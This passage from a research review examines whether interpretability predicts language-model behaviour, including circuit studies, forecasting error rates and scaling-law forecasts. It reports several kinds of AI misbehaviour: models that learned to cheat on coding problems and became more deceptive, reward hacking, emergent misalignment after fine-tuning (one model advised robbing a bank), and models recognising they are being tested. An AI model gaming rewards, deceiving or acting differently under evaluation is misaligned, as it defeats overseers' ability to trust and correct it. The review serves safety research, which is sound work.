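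In both cases, a forecaster who knew what to look for could have had some warning. Knowing what to look for is the hard part, and Barez and colleagues judge nearly all evidence of this kind to be retrospective. In the grammar case, the drop in the loss was a behavioral signal that something had changed, though it didn't show what.

### The same circuits in larger models?

Tigges and colleagues examined whether models of different sizes solve a task in the same way. They followed Pythia models through 154 checkpoints each, over 300 billion tokens of training. They measured behavior in models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. There were four tasks:

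| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary |
| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he |
| Greater than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are |

For each task and checkpoint, the study estimated how much each connection in the network mattered and kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

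Models of different sizes mostly learned a given task after similar amounts of training, and larger models did not always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion had learning curves more like that of the 160-million-parameter model. The relevant attention heads emerged at the same time as the ability or just before it.

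The indirect-object task also allowed a closer comparison, because earlier researchers had worked out the algorithm another model uses for it. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output. Further heads lower the probability of the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues measured what share of each step depended on the heads that this account assigns to it. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the answer. These shares stayed stable during training and were also high in the larger models.

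Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance did not collapse. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Studying a small model may therefore reveal which steps a larger one will use, but not which heads will carry them out or how many.

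Trott later found a similar pattern in simpler components called previous-token heads. Trott compared nine versions, trained from different random seeds, of each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at around update 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly all of them, and the amount of training alone accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how strong the best such head was. The heads' positions in the network varied much more. In larger models the heads appeared earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size for induction heads.

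All this evidence comes from one family of models trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often the tasks come up in the data, which would explain why models of different sizes learn each task at similar points in training. If so, the timing might change with a different dataset. The researchers traced the full algorithm across training for only one of the four tasks.

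The choice of tasks is a more serious limit for forecasting. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models could already do, so that they would have small-model circuits to compare. All but the smallest Pythia model performed about equally well in the end. The results therefore don't cover any ability that appears only in large models. Tigges and colleagues thought it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

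## Tests on trained language models and comparison with behavior-only forecasts

Users will give a language model inputs that its developers never tried. Researchers who know how the model solves a task may be able to predict when it will fail on such inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

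### Predicting which answers are wrong

One is a version of the indirect-object task that Tigges and colleagues traced in the Pythia models. For "Mary and John were working at the school. John decided to give a book to", the answer is "Mary". The main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. Researchers start from an algorithm that earlier interpretability work has proposed. Here, the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name and then copies the name in that position. The intermediate result ("first" or "second") is a variable.
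2. They find where the model stores the variable. They take two familiar prompts that the model answers correctly and copy a small part of its internal state from one run into the other. If that part holds "second", the model should now answer the other prompt with its second name. A training procedure adjusts which part to copy until this works as often as possible.
3. They give the model an unfamiliar prompt, perhaps with Chinese names, and note its answer. If it answers with the second name, the stored variable should be "second".
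4. They copy the stored variable from this run into runs on familiar prompts and count how often the model switches to the second name there. The more often it does, the more likely they judge the new answer to be correct.

If a model solved the new prompt in its usual way, its internal state should contain a usable variable. If it got its answer some other way, that variable will often be missing. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt, but the model has to answer first, so the method predicts whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be.

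Huang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of baseline. The first, a confidence score, is the probability that the model gave to its own answer, so it is a behavior-only forecast. The second, an ordinary probe, is a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state at a convenient place, such as the end of the prompt, whether or not the model uses that part of its state to solve the task.

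They scored every method by AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Li and colleagues also used for their parentheses networks. Here, AUC-ROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Because it depends only on ranking, a method can score well without predicting what share of the answers will be wrong.

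For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. The table gives one change per task. The confidence figure is the best of four versions, chosen in hindsight, which favors the baseline.

| Task | Change to the prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that is not repeated | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
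| Say whether a price lies in a range | Different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name the country a city is in | Worked examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Pretend not to know *Harry Potter* | Reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier baselines. Its advantage was largest where researchers understood the algorithm well, as with names and prices. They had only a very incomplete algorithm for the exam questions, because these range from abstract algebra to international law and have little in common except their format. No causal method beat the confidence score on exam questions in their familiar form.

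In the city task, each prompt began with two worked examples. When both example cities were in Vietnam, the model was right 89 percent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. When the examples were from Suriname, the model was right only 72 percent of the time, and confidence fell to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. Confidence, the behavior-only method, did worse when errors were more common, which is when a user would most need it.

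In this direct comparison, interpretability did better than a behavior-only forecast. But it only tested new inputs to the same model. To use the method on another model, researchers must first find the variables in that model, and they must already have a plausible algorithm for the task.

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants receive an olympiad problem that a model has solved and predict whether it would also solve altered versions. Before the competition, the organizers tried two simple baselines on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. A classifier based on signs of the model's confidence during reasoning was right 69 percent of the time and a probe was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The margins of error, about 10 and 7.5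 points respectively, are too large to establish which baseline is better. Neither used an algorithm that researchers had found in the model.

### A failure inferred from attention patterns

Knowing a mechanism can also suggest a failure that nobody has looked for. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens and can't see the page, so it must track how many characters it has used since the last line break. Certain attention heads help by attending from one line break to the previous one.

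Gurnee and colleagues also checked what these heads do in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attended to the characters `@@` instead. These characters are a delimiter in such records, so they may be a sensible place to restart the count. If so, inserting `@@` into ordinary prose should draw the heads' attention and disrupt the count. The researchers inserted it without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model's prediction of a line break got worse.

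Researchers then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately and left it as the model's top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly. Most of those looked like code, and many also drew the heads' attention away.

Someone who knew nothing about the heads could have found the weakness by testing enough character pairs, but would have had no particular reason to look there. As in the work of Huang and colleagues, the researchers made their prediction about a model whose internals they had already analyzed.

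### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

A fine-tuned model doesn't exist until someone trains it, so a forecast of how it will behave is closer to the claim in Nanda's list. But the forecaster can study the starting model, which is a big advantage over someone predicting the next generation of models.

Emergent misalignment is a good test because it surprised people. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, it may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

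To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and artificially strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misaligned answers. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

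The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study, but Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature by comparing misaligned models with the original, which makes the result less impressive. In a second experiment, more relevant to forecasting, they mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and fine-tuned a model on each mixture. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially when only 5 percent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

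The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

These warnings are useful because they show that a model has moved in a bad direction before the standard test detects it. But they come after fine-tuning, so they don't predict a dataset's effect before training. The only behavior-only baseline was the misalignment score on 44 prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test whether more prompts, or a careful reading of the training data, would have given the same warning. In the mixture experiment, someone who counted the bad examples would have known something was wrong at 5 percent.

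Later work addresses parts of this problem. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Strengthening single features made up to 62 percent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. These results suggest that the finding isn't limited to GPT-4o. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a way to extract the relevant part of a model's internal state before any misaligned version exists. A forecast would need something like this, because researchers can't predict misalignment in advance from a feature they can identify only in the misaligned model. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which signals available before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the resulting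 model would be.

### Forecasts that use no internals

Behavior-only forecasters have made more progress on predicting what larger models will be able to do. Prediction is hard when every existing model does no better than chance on a task, because there is no trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by fine-tuning today's models on the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a smaller scale than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowers that scale further.

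Snell and colleagues measured a model's strength by its training loss, $L$, and described performance on a task as flat until the loss falls below some point $E$:

$$\text{performance} = A \times \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

$B$ is roughly the score from guessing and $A$ is how fast performance rises after that point. $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

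The researchers fit $A$, $B$, $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to many small fine-tuning runs. They then set $D$ to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt and calculated the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to do the task.

Suppose (with invented figures, and $\alpha = 1$) that models begin to beat chance at a loss of 2.3 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, 2.2 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 250. This threshold falls by 0.1 each time the number of examples is cut to a quarter. At that rate, going from 250 examples to 5 lowers it by another 0.28, so a model that sees only five examples in its prompt should begin to succeed at a loss of about 1.82. An ordinary scaling law can then provide an estimate of the model size needed to reach that loss.

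The researchers fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted point was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked:

| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
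| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

The larger models already existed, so this was a test on held-out models, not a prediction made in advance. Snell and colleagues also made one forecast about a model that nobody had trained. They estimated that a version of Meta's Llama 2 would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult coding benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this estimate because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

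A factor of four in compute gives little warning when developers scale up quickly. Snell and colleagues contrast it with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved for tasks on which small models already show some ability. They also don't know why their method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability that is already there. Interpretability could help determine which explanation is right, and therefore when to trust the law. If fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities, for instance, the law might fail for abilities that small models lack.

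Other behavior-only forecasts deal with rare harms. A model may behave well in a test with thousands of queries and still do something dangerous when millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query in a small test will produce a given harmful behavior. The highest probability in the set rises in a regular way as the set grows. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries might have one chance in a billion of producing the behavior, the worst of 1,000 one in 10 million, and the worst of 10,000 one in 100,000. If the pattern held, the worst of a million queries would have one chance in ten.

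Jones and colleagues could forecast behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. Their forecasts concern heavier use of an existing model, so, like the work of Huang and colleagues, they don't support extrapolation to future models.

Barez and colleagues also report that Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what people want. The forecast had an AUC-ROC of 0.82. It used general measurements of the training run, such as how varied the model's outputs were, and did not require explaining the model's mechanisms.

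### Are there better ways to predict?

In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël wrote in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that there were better ways than interpretability to predict what future systems would be able to do. He suggested reading the papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference; looking at systems such as AutoGPT, which has a language model plan and carry out tasks by itself; and following DeepMind's news feed. These are informal methods, and none of them gives a forecast that anyone can score. Snell and colleagues' work is much better evidence for his claim than anything he cited.

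Behavior-only forecasts have done better than interpretability at predicting the abilities of larger models. Snell and colleagues can predict roughly when a model will start to solve school mathematics problems, and interpretability has no comparable result. Even the formula that Aoyama and colleagues found for the formation of induction heads, which is an internal event, uses only training settings.

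His broader claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Two results now make this harder to defend. Huang and colleagues made better predictions on unfamiliar inputs than confidence scores did, and Li and colleagues predicted better from attention patterns than from training settings when the settings were new. None of the work described here seriously compares predictions made with and without interpretability for fine-tuning.

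Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own post and gave each claim a rough probability of being correct. He put the claim about predicting future systems above 90 percent. He was unsure about the broader claim (between 30 and 70 percent), but still thought it basically right, and could not name a mechanistic technique that beat other methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He had become more optimistic about interpretability in general, partly because sparse autoencoders worked better than he had expected, and he wrote that he had been too dismissive of the value of scientific understanding.

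Nanda largely agreed with two replies to the original post that defend interpretability on grounds other than its record on prediction. Richard Ngo thought it was a mistake to judge new science by its foreseeable uses, since no one could have listed the uses of electricity before it was understood. He considered interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning and thought that was reason enough to pursue it, although he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

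Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described interpretability as a bet on creating new tools that alignment techniques could use, and thought it very hard to predict which tools those would be. He also wanted researchers to try their methods on practical tasks, because a researcher who has misunderstood a model will fail at them.

If Ngo is right, better prediction might come eventually, as it has in other sciences that gained a good theory. But his argument would justify the research even if prediction never improved, so it can't count as evidence for the second item in Nanda's list. Shah's point about practical tasks is more useful here, since forecasting is a task that would expose a mistaken account of a model.

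Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, argued that mechanistic interpretability probably won't be useful at all unless it can explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model very well. He noted that existing explanations usually perform worse than much smaller models. Huang and colleagues improved predictions using a single variable in a model that nobody fully understands, which counts against the strongest version of his claim. Their results fit a weaker version, though, because the improvement was smallest where they knew least about the algorithm.

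In his 2025 talk about his team's change of direction, Nanda first discussed Anthropic's investigation of a finished model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a case study. The investigation was about evaluation awareness, which is whether a model recognizes that it is being tested.

Barez and colleagues judge nearly all early-warning evidence from model internals to be retrospective. They want researchers to make predictions before the outcome is known, and consider early-warning signals unreliable until they have been tested this way. Their main example of forecasting in advance is work by Biderman and colleagues (2023), who tried to predict which passages a large model would memorize from its training data. Those forecasts used smaller models and partly trained versions of the large model, and did not depend on understanding how these models stored the text.
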